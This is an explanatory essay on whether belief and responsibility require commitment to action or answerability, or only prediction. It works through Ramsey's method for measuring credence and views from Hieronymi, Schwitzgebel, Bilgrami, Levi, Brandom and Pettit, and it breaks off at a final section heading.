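# Whether belief and responsibility require commitment to action or only prediction

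## What the dispute is about

English-speaking philosophers usually take believing something to mean taking it to be true. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what more a belief requires. Some hold that a believer must be ready to act on what she believes, or must answer for it when asked for her reasons, and that something that only predicts therefore has no beliefs. Others hold that a good expectation of what will happen is already a belief. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can bear responsibility without having committed herself to something.

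The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's *Decision and Prediction* (2026) starts with two players who each say they are going to lose a match. The first expects to lose because her opponent is stronger, while the second has decided to throw her match, say to rest a sore shoulder. The first answered the question "will I lose?" by looking at the evidence, and the second answered "shall I lose?" by considering the reasons for losing. The opponent's wins in their last six meetings are evidence that the first player will lose, but they give her no reason to lose on purpose. The sore shoulder is a reason to lose, but it helps someone predict the result only if they think the player will act on it.

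To predict is to form a view of what will happen, based on evidence about what is likely. To decide is to settle what to do, based on reasons for or against doing it. A player, her coach, or a stranger can predict whether she will lose, but only she can decide whether to lose. If she predicts that she will lose, she forms a belief about herself, whereas if she decides to lose, she forms an intention.

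No amount of predicting adds up to deciding. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in someone's brain and have told her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, and her believing it does not get her out of the chair. If she is to go for a walk on purpose, and not merely have her body marched about, she must decide to go, so the scientists have to bring about that decision as well. Still, predictions often feed decisions. A player may throw a match because she expects to lose it anyway and would like to save her strength. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, see a real difficulty here, which is how an agent can take such evidence into account without turning her decision into an estimate of what she is going to do. (Hieronymi thinks that a person can even be certain of her own choice while she is still making it.)

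On Hieronymi's account, the player who predicts that she will lose the match has an ordinary belief, so the example distinguishes prediction from decision but not from belief. Because the player also has wants and plans, the example doesn't settle whether something that only made predictions would have any beliefs. Most of the dispute is about that question.

### Credence, utility and the umbrella

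Beliefs come in two forms, and arguments about belief and action often concern only one of them. Full belief is taking a proposition to be true, so it has no degrees and is either correct or incorrect. Credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1. If the afternoon stays dry, someone who fully believed it would rain was mistaken, but someone whose credence in rain was 0.6 was not obviously mistaken.

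Credences get their grip on action through decision theory, which pairs them with utilities. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, and not of money or pleasure. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

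Here $A$ is an act, $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is the agent's credence that $o$ will occur, supposing she does $A$. According to the theory, she should choose the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, since she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it behind is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains.

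$$EU(\text{take}) = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

So she should take it. Had her credence in rain been below 0.5, leaving it would have come out ahead.

The walker's credence in rain affects what she should do, but only in combination with her utilities. Suppose she minds the rain a little less, so that a wet walk is worth 2, a dry walk with the umbrella 4 and a dry walk without it 8. She still ranks the three outcomes in the same order and still gives rain a probability of 0.6. But leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$, against 4 for taking it, so she should now leave it. This gives modest support to the view that belief requires more than prediction, but opponents can reply that her belief about the rain was complete before anyone asked what she wanted.

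A disposition, a related notion that does not require numbers, is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise. The walker who would reach for her umbrella if she saw dark clouds has that disposition even on a cloudless day and while she is asleep.

### Two senses of commitment

A person can work out that one act scores 5 and another 4 without settling on either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, many philosophers of action now think that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, because intentions have their own role in planning ahead and in starting and guiding action. Commitment in the practical sense belongs with intention. It means being settled on a course of action and keeping to it unless there is reason to reconsider. For example, someone committed to going for a walk looks for her shoes and does not reconsider the walk at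 every street corner.

A person with a commitment, in the normative sense, is bound by a standard and can justifiably be criticized for falling short of it. Bilgrami uses this sense of commitment to describe belief in *Self Knowledge and Resentment*. Someone who believes that there is a table in front of her is committed to believing that running hard into it would injure her, even if she never draws that conclusion. Bilgrami contrasts commitments with dispositions. A person can repeatedly fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, but if she regularly fails to reach for her umbrella under dark clouds, she has little disposition to reach for it.

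Bilgrami's table example is a case of normative commitment without practical commitment. A man who has not noticed what follows from his belief about the table falls short of a standard, but he has not decided to do anything. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, describes the general pattern, in which anyone who believes one thing, and believes that a second follows from it, is committed to the second whether or not she believes it.

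Someone can also be committed to an action without being open to criticism for abandoning it. Suppose a man in a bar judges that he ought to go home but decides to have another drink. He orders, waits twenty minutes for a slow barman and turns down a lift, so he is practically committed to the drink. Yet if he had dropped the plan and gone home, nobody could have criticised him for not having the drink. *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* relies partly on such cases, in which people act against their own judgement, to deny that committing one's will to something amounts to endorsing a normative principle. Every intention may still bring with it a requirement to take the necessary means or give up the end, but the man would also meet that requirement by going home, so it does not bind him to the drink.

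Someone who complains that a mere predictor "isn't committed to anything" may mean that it has no plans or that it cannot be fairly criticized. Evidence for one complaint may not support the other.

One form of fair criticism rests on answerability, which means being properly open to the demand to give one's reasons for a belief or an act. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, takes the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe observed that when people act intentionally, others can properly ask them why. "No reason" is an acceptable reply, just as "none" is an acceptable reply to someone who asks how much money is in your pocket. But the question doesn't apply if the person can say "I didn't know I was doing that". Hieronymi extends this to belief. Someone who believes that the butler did it must be prepared to be asked why, and the answer called for is considerations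 that bear on the butler's guilt, not the story of how she came to suspect him.

A person is accountable for a belief or an act when it is appropriate to praise, blame or sanction her for it. Both players from the lost match are answerable, one for her forecast and the other for choosing to throw her match. Only the player who threw her match would normally face resentment from people who had paid to see a contest.

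### Four claims

The thesis that belief and responsibility require commitment, and that prediction is not enough for either, runs together four claims that can stand or fall separately:

- (a) Nothing is a belief unless it bears on action.
- (b) Nothing is a belief unless its holder must answer for it.
- (c) Nobody is responsible for anything except through a commitment.
- (d) Prediction alone supplies none of these: neither a bearing on action, nor answerability, nor commitment.

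Much depends on the word "only", or on equivalents such as "unless", "except" and "alone". Hardly anyone denies that beliefs often bear on action, but claim (a) says that only what bears on action is a belief. A single belief with no bearing on action would refute it. The survey article *Full & Partial Belief* gives a possible example, a Muscovite of the 1930s who believes that Stalin's terror is wrong but never shows it in anything she does. Defenders of (a) can reply that whole systems of belief bear on action, and single beliefs do so only as parts of them. The Muscovite's beliefs also include her fear of the police, which explains her silence. Claim (a) does not imply that everything that bears on action, such as a habit or desire, is a belief.

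The restriction in (b) excludes believers who cannot give reasons. An adult who says the butler did it plausibly owes some account of why she thinks so, but it is much harder to accept that only creatures who owe such an account have beliefs. A dog that waits by the cupboard seems to believe that its food is in there, and nobody can properly ask the dog for its grounds. The restriction is also open to doubt for adults. Tebben argues in *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is* that believing a proposition and being committed to its truth are distinct states, although people are often in both at once. If that is right, belief could occur without the commitment, and (b) would need some other support.

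The force of "only" in (c) depends on the sense of commitment. In the practical sense, (c) means that people are responsible only for what results from something they had settled on. This seems too strong. A babysitter who forgets a running bath never planned a flood and may not have foreseen one, but Hieronymi allows that people can be responsible for results they merely ought to have foreseen, since they can have obligations about things they never decided. In the normative sense, (c) is close to a truism, because nobody can justly blame the babysitter for missing a standard that did not apply to her. An interesting version of (c) has to lie between these two, and its defenders need to explain where.

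The other three claims state what belief or responsibility needs, while (d) states what prediction lacks, and its word "alone" excludes everything that normally accompanies a prediction in a human life. A weather station, for example, might put the chance of rain at 0.6 and do nothing else. It has no utilities and no decisions to make. Yet a walker uses its output to decide whether to carry an umbrella, so in one sense its prediction bears on action. To exclude the station, a defender of (d) has to add that the action must belong to whatever makes the prediction. The addition is reasonable, but (a) needs it too if the two claims are to work together.

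Claim (d) alone does not imply that a mere predictor has no beliefs. Someone who rejects both (a) and (b) can accept that prediction brings neither readiness to act nor answerability, and still count it as belief. The conclusion that mere predictors believe nothing requires (d) together with (a) or (b), while the conclusion that they are responsible for nothing requires (d) together with (c). An argument that establishes one of these conclusions therefore does not establish the other.

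The dispute is among three main views of belief. On the first, belief is a readiness to act, so what someone believes depends on what *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* calls her overall pattern of actions and reactions, and not just on what she sincerely affirms. On the second, belief is a normative commitment to the truth of a proposition, and the believer must answer for it. On the third, an expectation that responds to evidence is already a belief. This usage is familiar from cognitive psychology, where, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* notes, beliefs are called "expectations" and "credences". Some philosophers go further and hold that action is itself a kind of prediction, which would put the contrast between action and prediction in doubt.

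## The view that a belief is a readiness to act

Alexander Bain put his discussion of belief at the end of his treatment of the will in *The Emotions and the Will* (1859) because he took belief to be "essentially related to the active part of our being". Thirty years earlier, James Mill had explained belief as an association between ideas, which makes it a matter for the intellect. An example shows the appeal of Bain's approach. Two people looking at thin ice may imagine equally vividly that it will hold, but only the one who believes it will is ready to walk out on it.

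Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, learned of the idea from Nicholas St John Green, a lawyer in his discussion group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the early 1870s. Green often urged the group to apply Bain's definition of belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Peirce later thought that pragmatism, roughly the doctrine that a claim's meaning lies in the practical difference its truth would make, was little more than a corollary of this definition.

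In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce wrote that a belief need not make a person act at once. It disposes them to act in a certain way when the occasion arises, much as a habit of the nerves makes the mouth water at the smell of a peach. Doubt creates no such disposition, but it irritates people into inquiring until the doubt is gone. A year later, in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear", he argued that two beliefs that produce the same rule of action are the same belief, however different they feel, just as a tune played in two keys is still the same tune.

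Peirce eventually accepted, as a consequence of this view, that the established truths of pure science are not matters for belief, and that scientists have merely stopped inquiring into them for the time being. Yet an astronomer who thinks that a distant galaxy has a black hole at its centre surely believes it. Peirce probably conceded more than he had to, since she would also act on it by pointing her telescope there, or by betting on the result if offered a bet.

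### Ramsey on feeling and action

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who had read Peirce, made the view quantitative in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He was arguing against John Maynard Keynes, who held that probabilities are logical relations between propositions and that people can perceive them. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive any such relations. As Patrick Suppes observes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006), this is a psychological argument, and it left Ramsey needing a psychological account of what a degree of belief is.

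He considered and rejected the suggestion that a degree of belief is the strength of a feeling of conviction. Such feelings would be hard to put numbers on and, more seriously, people often have no feeling at all about their firmest beliefs. For example, hardly anyone walking across a floor has a feeling of conviction that it will hold them.

Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which the believer is prepared to act on it. He compared this with the way physicists first measured electric current by how far a wire made a nearby compass needle swing, when they could only guess at what current was. He did not require every belief to produce an act, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

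Ramsey counted only some habits of this sort as beliefs. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, describes how he distinguished beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images from mere habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of a food it has learned is harmful. His theory of degrees of belief was about conscious beliefs.

The traditional way to measure a degree of belief was to offer a bet and see what odds the person would take. Ramsey thought this method basically sound but inexact. An extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion.

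### The crossroads

Ramsey's own example uses no money. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road she thinks is right, though she isn't sure, and sees a man some way off across the fields. Whether she goes over to ask him depends on how tiresome the walk is, how bad it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how confident she is. The surer she is of the road, the less far she will go to check, so Ramsey used the furthest distance she would go as a measure of her confidence.

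Let $r$ be the utility of arriving at the right place, $w$ the utility of arriving at the wrong one, and $f(x)$ the cost of walking $x$ yards to ask. Let $p$ be her credence that she is on the right road. If she carries on without asking, her expected utility is $pr + (1-p)w$. If she asks, and the man knows the way, she is sure to arrive, so she gets $r - f(x)$. At the furthest distance she would go, $d$, the two are equal:

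$$p\,r + (1-p)\,w = r - f(d)$$

which rearranges to

$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r - w}$$

Suppose that being right rather than wrong about the road adds 10 to her utility, and that the longest walk she would accept lowers it by 2. Her credence is then $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. If $w = 0$ and $r = 10$, carrying on has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, and asking has the same expected utility, $10 - 2 = 8$. If the longest walk she would accept lowered her utility by 5, her credence would be 0.5.

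The calculation requires knowing that being right is worth 10 to her. If it were worth only 4, the same walk would indicate a credence of 0.5, and if it were worth 20, a credence of 0.9. Someone who watched her cross the field could not tell whether she was fairly sure of the road and cared a great deal about arriving, or was quite unsure and cared less. Hedden (2015), in *Believing and Acting*, notes that a person's actions would be rational under many different pairs of credences and utilities. An observer needs her utilities to work out her credences, but he would ordinarily work out her utilities from her choices, which requires knowing her credences.

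### Ramsey's way out of the circle

Ramsey looked for one credence that an observer could identify before knowing the size of any utility. He began with a proposition that is "ethically neutral" for the traveller, meaning that she values two worlds equally if they differ only in whether it is true. The proposition that a stranger's coin will land heads is usually ethically neutral.

Next he needed to know that her credence in heads was 1/2. Suppose she would rather have supper with friends than spend the night in a ditch. Offer her supper if the coin lands heads and the ditch if it lands tails, or else the same gamble with heads and tails swapped. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, then, writing $q$ for her credence in heads and $S$ and $D$ for the utilities of supper and ditch,

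$$qS + (1-q)D = qD + (1-q)S$$

so $(2q - 1)(S - D) = 0$. Since she prefers supper, $S - D$ is not zero, and $q$ must be 1/2. The observer has used the order of her preferences but not their size.

With such a coin he can compare the gaps between outcomes. Take four outcomes with utilities $u_1$ to $u_4$. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her the first on heads and the fourth on tails, and a gamble that gives her the second on heads and the third on tails. Heads and tails each count for half, so

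$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_3$$

and therefore $u_1 - u_2 = u_3 - u_4$. The two gaps are the same size. Enough comparisons like this yield a scale of utility that works like a thermometer, on which the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary but differences can be compared.

We can assign the traveller's ditch a value of 0 and her supper a value of 1. If she is indifferent between sleeping in a barn and tossing the coin for supper or the ditch, the barn is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between a bed at an inn and tossing the coin for supper or the barn, the inn is worth 0.75.

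Now the observer can return to the road. Let him offer her the inn for certain, or else the left-hand road, which will take her to supper if it is the right road and to the ditch if it is the wrong one. If she is indifferent, her credence that the left-hand road is right is a ratio of two differences in utility:

$$p = \frac{U(\text{inn}) - U(\text{ditch})}{U(\text{supper}) - U(\text{ditch})} = \frac{0.75 - 0}{1 - 0} = 0.75$$

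Changing the scale does not change the ratio. If the ditch were 20 and supper 60, the inn would be 50, and the ratio would still be $30/40$.

So Ramsey could measure both credence and utility from choices alone, as long as the choices were orderly enough. This answers the circularity objection, but it assumes a good deal. The traveller has to maximise expected utility at every step and take seriously offers that nobody could make good on. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had persuaded his subject that he had the powers of the Almighty. The method also needs an ethically neutral proposition, such as one about how a suitable coin lands, although Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 did without such propositions in return for other assumptions. Ramsey knew that people don't behave quite like this, and compared his theory to Newton's mechanics, which is still useful even though it is false.

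It is less clear that Ramsey's method supports the claim that belief *is* a readiness to act. Physicists measured current by the movement of a needle, but the current was not that movement. Similarly, someone could accept every step of the method and hold that choices are only good evidence of how confident people are. Ramsey himself soon replaced the psychological version. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, credences describe how an agent's choices fit together and are no longer a quantity for psychologists to measure.

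### Stalnaker's pragmatic picture

Robert Stalnaker made the stronger claim in *Inquiry* (1984), calling it the "pragmatic picture". In the passage that Hedden quotes, Stalnaker argues that because rational creatures are essentially agents, beliefs and desires are whatever states explain their actions. On this picture, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Stalnaker allowed that idle wishes and purely theoretical beliefs are only indirectly connected with action. A being that had beliefs but could not act at all would be a harder case for his view.

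Each of these definitions mentions the other state, so the traveller's walk across the field fits many pairs of belief and desire here too. David Lewis, who held a similar view, narrowed the choice differently from Ramsey. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must assign him beliefs and desires that make sense of his behaviour. If Karl's arm goes up, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that would make raising it a good idea. Karl's beliefs should also be reasonable given what he has seen, and Hedden adds that they should fit his emotions, such as his surprise on finding that something is false. Karl's beliefs are those that the best overall interpretation assigns to him, and if several interpretations tie, there is no fact about which is right.

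Bringing in evidence makes the view more plausible but less distinctive. Suppose someone has seen many polls that put the Republicans ahead, yet bets on the Democrats at even odds. Hedden's account naturally suggests that she still expects the Republicans to win, and that her bet is either irrational or a show of support. Her evidence then counts for more than her bet in determining what she believes. Someone who thinks belief is an expectation based on evidence would agree, and would ask why belief has to involve action at all.

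### Affirming equality without living by it

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that what people believe depends more on their conduct than on what they would sincerely say. The main case in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He votes accordingly, tips generously and argues about it with his uncle. But he also corners a man clearing tables at a diner to assure him that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and both of them can hear that it sounds false. He steps aside in hallways for people in good suits. He hardly notices when a well-dressed customer interrupts a shop assistant who is serving a shabby one, but he finds it rude when a shabby customer interrupts a well-dressed one.

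Schwitzgebel calls his view pragmatic. The opposing view, which he calls intellectualist, is that sincere endorsement is enough or nearly enough for belief. He thinks Daniel is somewhere between believing what he says and not believing it, rather than lying or believing the opposite. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Against Intellectualism about Belief*, compares such people to a man who is brave in battle and a coward elsewhere. One can simply call him brave when talking about battle, but there is no plain answer to whether he is brave in general.

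The argument for this verdict is partly about how to use the word "belief". Once someone knows everything about what Daniel says, does and feels, no further fact settles whether to call his state a belief, so philosophers have to choose. Schwitzgebel argues that a term this central should go to the most important thing it could plausibly name, which is how people act and react across their lives, and that "judgment" can name what Daniel affirms. He also thinks the intellectualist usage makes self-examination too comfortable. Under that usage, a parent who says her children's happiness matters more than their grades could confirm that she believes it just by noticing that she sounds sincere, even if every conversation at dinner is about grades.

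Several philosophers have held that sincere judgement is enough for belief. Saul Kripke proposed that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes the proposition it expresses. L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that a proposition is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Tamar Gendler counts people like Daniel as believing what they endorse, and attributes their conflicting behaviour to "alief", her term for a more automatic kind of response. These views easily explain why people usually know what they believe without studying their own conduct. They also offer a simple explanation of shame. If Daniel lies awake over what he said at the diner, it is presumably because he believes the man deserved better.

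One of Schwitzgebel's readers raised a related worry about religious people who sin through weakness. Schwitzgebel replied that a person can count as believing she should do something she rarely does if she feels guilty, makes serious plans to avoid temptation and asks her friends for help. On this view, Daniel's sleepless night would bring him closer to believing in equality. The reply is reasonable, but it counts guilt as part of belief, and guilt is more a reaction than a readiness to act, so the resulting view is broader than Bain's.

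The argument from importance will not persuade everyone either. People ascribe beliefs to report what someone would say and to predict what she will do. Usually the two agree. For example, a student who believes that class starts at two will say so and turn up at two. When a person's words and actions differ, a historian of ideas may care more about what the person would have defended in argument, while someone deciding whether to hire Daniel as a manager will care more about how he treats the staff.

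Daniel's case also doesn't settle whether every belief must bear on action, because his egalitarian convictions affect how he votes and tips. Cohen's definition more directly challenges the view that belief is a readiness to act, since it allows for a belief that never affects conduct.

### Whether acting can settle what one believes

If what people believe depends partly on what they do, and they control what they do, then they seem to have some control over what they believe. Hedden accepts this conclusion, though most philosophers think nobody can believe at will.

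His example uses atoms of tritium, which have a half-life of 12.26 years. Someone may accept or decline a series of bets on whether an atom will decay within that time. Each bet pays $n$ dollars if it does and $n - 1$ dollars, a loss, if it doesn't, with $n$ running from 0 to 1. Suppose that neither her evidence nor her emotions favour one credence over another. If she accepts exactly the bets where $n$ is at least 0.5, the best interpretation gives her a credence of 0.5. If she had accepted every bet from 0.25 upwards, she would have counted as having a different credence. Hedden says that it would be 0.25, but this is a slip. With credence $x$, a bet's expected value is

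$$xn + (1-x)(n-1) = n - (1-x)$$

so accepting from 0.25 upwards fits a credence of 0.75. His argument needs only two different credences, and it still has them.

This control is odd because, by betting differently, the gambler would have made it true that she had a different credence all along, rather than changing her mind. Hedden suspects that she could not use this control on purpose. If she set out to believe that the atom would decay and bet accordingly, the best interpretation would probably be that she wanted to believe it. He also grants that cases like the tritium bets are rare and may never occur.

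Even the rare cases are doubtful. People normally use their credences to decide which bets to take. If the gambler's bets determine her credence, she has no definite credence to consult while choosing and must pick a cut-off arbitrarily. It is then at least as natural to say that she had no precise credence and just picked. The argument is also weaker on versions of the view that tie belief to dispositions, as Ramsey's comparison with arsenic does. If the gambler was already disposed to bet in one of these ways, her bets reveal what she already believed rather than determine it. Hedden replies that people also have some control over their dispositions. That is true, but changing a disposition usually takes practice, and few philosophers have denied that people can change their beliefs slowly and indirectly.

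Hedden hopes this limited control can explain how people can be at fault for what they believe. Suppose a woman's evidence supports the belief that it will rain, but she leaves her umbrella at home, and the best explanation is that she doesn't believe it will rain. If she had taken the umbrella, as she should have given her evidence, she would have counted as believing it. She was free to take it, so on Hedden's account she was free to have the belief she ought to have had.

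The case of the polls undermines this one. If her evidence for rain were overwhelming, she would count as believing it would rain whether or not she took the umbrella, and leaving it behind would just be foolish. Her choice can determine whether she counts as believing only when the evidence is weak enough for the act to outweigh it. So she has least control over her belief when her evidence is strongest, which is also when failing to believe would be hardest to excuse.

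## The view that a belief is a commitment one must answer for

Some philosophers hold that beliefs are commitments. A person can violate a commitment, but not a disposition. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat and then forgets has still promised, which is why the neighbour can complain. On this view, a believer can likewise fall short of her belief without losing it.

This changes the verdict on Daniel, the graduate student who sincerely insists on equality but condescends to the man clearing tables. Schwitzgebel placed him somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it. Bilgrami (2010) says in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* that someone has a commitment if she is prepared to accept criticism and try to do better when she notices that she has fallen short of it. If a friend told Daniel how he had sounded at the diner, and he accepted the criticism and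 tried to change, then he believes in equality but doesn't live up to it.

Bilgrami's own example is a woman who says she believes her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is anxious about it. Bilgrami thinks she does believe she is healthy, although it would be simpler to say she is wrong about what she believes. He thinks she also believes, without being aware of it, that she may be ill. Her anxious behaviour comes from dispositions that conflict with her commitment.

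Bilgrami argues that, given how she behaves, her statement can be sincere only if she would accept criticism if she noticed her anxious behaviour, and would try to do better. Those are also the conditions for having the commitment, so nobody can sincerely avow a commitment that she lacks. This seems too strict a standard for sincerity. If her friends pointed out how often she takes her pulse and she just shrugged, Bilgrami would have to call her original statement insincere, even though she was not trying to mislead anyone.

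Being prepared to accept criticism also looks like a disposition. Bilgrami allows that commitments may involve such higher-order dispositions, but he holds that a belief is more than a set of dispositions to behave. He adapts an argument from G. E. Moore. Someone who knows she is fully disposed to do something can still sensibly ask whether she ought to do it, whereas nobody who knows that a man is a bachelor can sensibly ask whether he is unmarried. So "commitment" does not mean "disposition". An opponent may reply that the two words could still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. Bilgrami answers that a rational person could deny that they do, so "commitment" must have a meaning of its own. If that meaning is also explained in terms of dispositions, Moore's question can be asked again.

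At most, this argument shows that an "ought" is not a tendency. Someone who thinks belief is a readiness to act can accept that, since she never claimed belief was an "ought", and still deny that the word "belief" refers to the commitment. Bilgrami himself holds that the word can refer to either the tendency or the commitment.

### Commitment and performance

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who worked on how inquirers should change their minds, distinguished a commitment from the performance that fulfils it. *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) describes a man, Jones, who believes that Bill is Joe's father. This can mean that Jones is committed to the belief and so ought to have certain dispositions, that he has some of those dispositions, or that he has acted on them. For example, he might be disposed to say yes if asked, or to include Joe in a party for all Bill's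 children. If Jones forgets to put Joe on the guest list, he has performed badly but is still committed, and he ought to take steps to do better.

On Levi's account, people are committed to everything that follows logically from what they believe. This would be absurd as a description of their dispositions, since some of the consequences are theorems that nobody will ever prove. It is also a strange obligation, because nobody could meet it in full. Levi softens it by requiring people to improve their performance, for example by checking a calculation or writing down a guest list.

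Levi also denied that full belief is just the highest possible credence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that it has not landed heads after $n$ tosses is $(1/2)^n$, which shrinks towards 0, so the probability that the game will end is 1, but it might still go on forever. A person can therefore have a credence of 1 that the game will end without fully believing it, because full belief, on his view, rules out any serious possibility of being wrong. He thought that only full beliefs can be false, so an inquirer who wants to avoid error has to watch her full beliefs.

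### Keeping score in a conversation

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom described commitments in terms of what speakers hold each other to. Each person in a conversation keeps score of what everyone is committed and entitled to. Someone who asserts a claim becomes committed to it and its consequences, and becomes responsible for defending it if there is good reason to question it. They are entitled to the claim if their grounds for it are good enough.

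Suppose Ruth tells her flatmate Theo that their only door key is in the blue jar. Theo adds this claim to her score, along with what follows from it, for example that the key is not in her coat. He also treats her as entitled to the claim, since he has no reason yet to question it. If he repeats it to a visitor who asks how he knows, he can refer the visitor to Ruth.

Theo then mentions that Ruth's brother took the blue jar to a charity shop that morning, and Ruth agrees. She is now committed to the claim that the key is at the charity shop, even if she hasn't noticed. Theo could have put this on her score from the start, because he works out the consequences of her claims using what he takes to be true. It appears on the score she keeps for herself only once she has accepted what he says about the jar.

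When Theo asks why she thinks the key was in the jar, Ruth says that she put it there last night. Then she remembers locking the front door with it at noon. If the key left in the morning, she could not have had it at noon. In Brandom's terms the two claims are incompatible, meaning that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Ruth is committed to both, so she is entitled to neither until she gives one up. She withdraws her claim about the jar and checks her coat pocket.

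The score does not depend on how confident Ruth felt or what odds she would have taken. But it is less clear what sort of "ought" it involves. Brandom compared commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. People are normally permitted to do what they are obliged to do, yet Ruth was committed to claims she was not entitled to make. Laurier rejects the comparison in *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?* and doubts that commitment in Brandom's sense is normative at all. If Laurier is right, the score might record what follows from Ruth's words without implying that she does anything wrong by ignoring those consequences.

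### Settling a question

Ruth could have believed that the key was in the jar without telling anyone. To cover such cases, the commitment has to come with believing, not only with asserting. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that it does. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the butler is innocent also takes it to be true, in a way, but others can demand that she show he is innocent only if she believes it. Hieronymi concludes that to believe something is to take it to be true in a way that leaves one answerable for it.

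On her account, people form a belief by settling a question. The butler's motive and his interest in poisons bear on whether he did it, and anyone who finds them convincing thereby believes that he did. Other considerations bear only on whether the belief would be good to have. Suppose a witness will be killed unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is innocent, and she is a terrible liar. She has an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent. But if that reason convinces her, she comes to believe only that it would be good to think him innocent, and she still thinks he did it.

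The same fact can be evidence for a belief and make the belief useful. Suppose a student whose exam is next Wednesday notices that today is Friday. This is evidence that she will do well, because she has time to study. It also makes it useful for her to believe that she will do well, because she would like to enjoy the weekend. Only her having time to study supports her answer to the question of how the exam will go.

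Bain could distinguish believing from supposing by action rather than answerability, since someone who only supposes that the ice will hold does not walk out on it. Hieronymi's account explains the case of the witness better. The witness has a strong motive to act as if the butler were innocent, but however skilfully she did so, she would still not have settled the question of his guilt in his favour.

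Richard Moran reached a similar view by considering how people know their own minds. A person asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky rather than searching her own behaviour for clues. *Belief as a Cognitive and Practical Commitment* (Djigo, 2013) describes Moran's discussion of a gambler, borrowed from Jean-Paul Sartre, who has resolved to quit. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about his past from which to predict what he will do tonight, it no longer restrains him. It binds him only as long as he stands by his reasons for it. In Moran's view, beliefs are likewise "up to" the believer because they depend on her assessment of the reasons, but this does not mean she can adopt them at will.

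Moran thought one could ask of any belief whether it is true and how it disposes the believer to act, but that for the believer the question of truth comes first. Djigo goes further and calls belief a practical commitment as well. Someone who believes that the house is on fire has a reason to jump into the canal, but the belief doesn't settle what she will do, since she may run back upstairs for the cat.

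### Reports, avowals and pledges

Philip Pettit explains why people would want to take on commitments by speaking. They need others to rely on them, and their words give others little reason to do so if they can easily excuse themselves later. *Minds that speak form commitments and community* describes his three ways of conveying an attitude, which differ in the excuses they leave open.

Suppose a woman tells a friend that she believes the ferry runs on Sundays, and then books a taxi round the bay. If she was only reporting her state of mind, she can say that she misread the evidence about herself, or that she has since changed her mind. If she was avowing the belief, she spoke from having made up her mind about the ferry, so she cannot claim to have misread herself, but she can still say that she has since seen a new timetable. If she pledged to take the Sunday ferry, the new timetable does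 not excuse her either, though a broken leg would.

| | "I misread my own mind" | "I have changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Report | available | available |
| Avowal | given up | available |
| Pledge | given up | given up |

Pettit argues that people can pledge intentions but not beliefs. To pledge her belief about the ferry, the woman would have to promise to keep it whatever the timetable showed, and it would then no longer be a response to evidence. The comparison between beliefs and promises is therefore limited, because a believer must answer for her belief but does not have to keep it.

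An avowal is, in Pettit's words, a bet on oneself "to act as if p". *knowing what you love* (2006) summarises a related proposal by Victoria McGeer, that people who avow an attitude are committed to living and reasoning in accordance with it, and have enough control over themselves to make the avowal come true. Both proposals explain why a speaker has to act on what she says, but they give less support to claim (b), that nothing is a belief unless its holder must answer for it. The woman judged that the ferry runs on Sundays before she told anyone, and Pettit grants that judging it practically ensures believing it. When she spoke, she added a commitment to a belief she already had.

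### MacFarlane's plank

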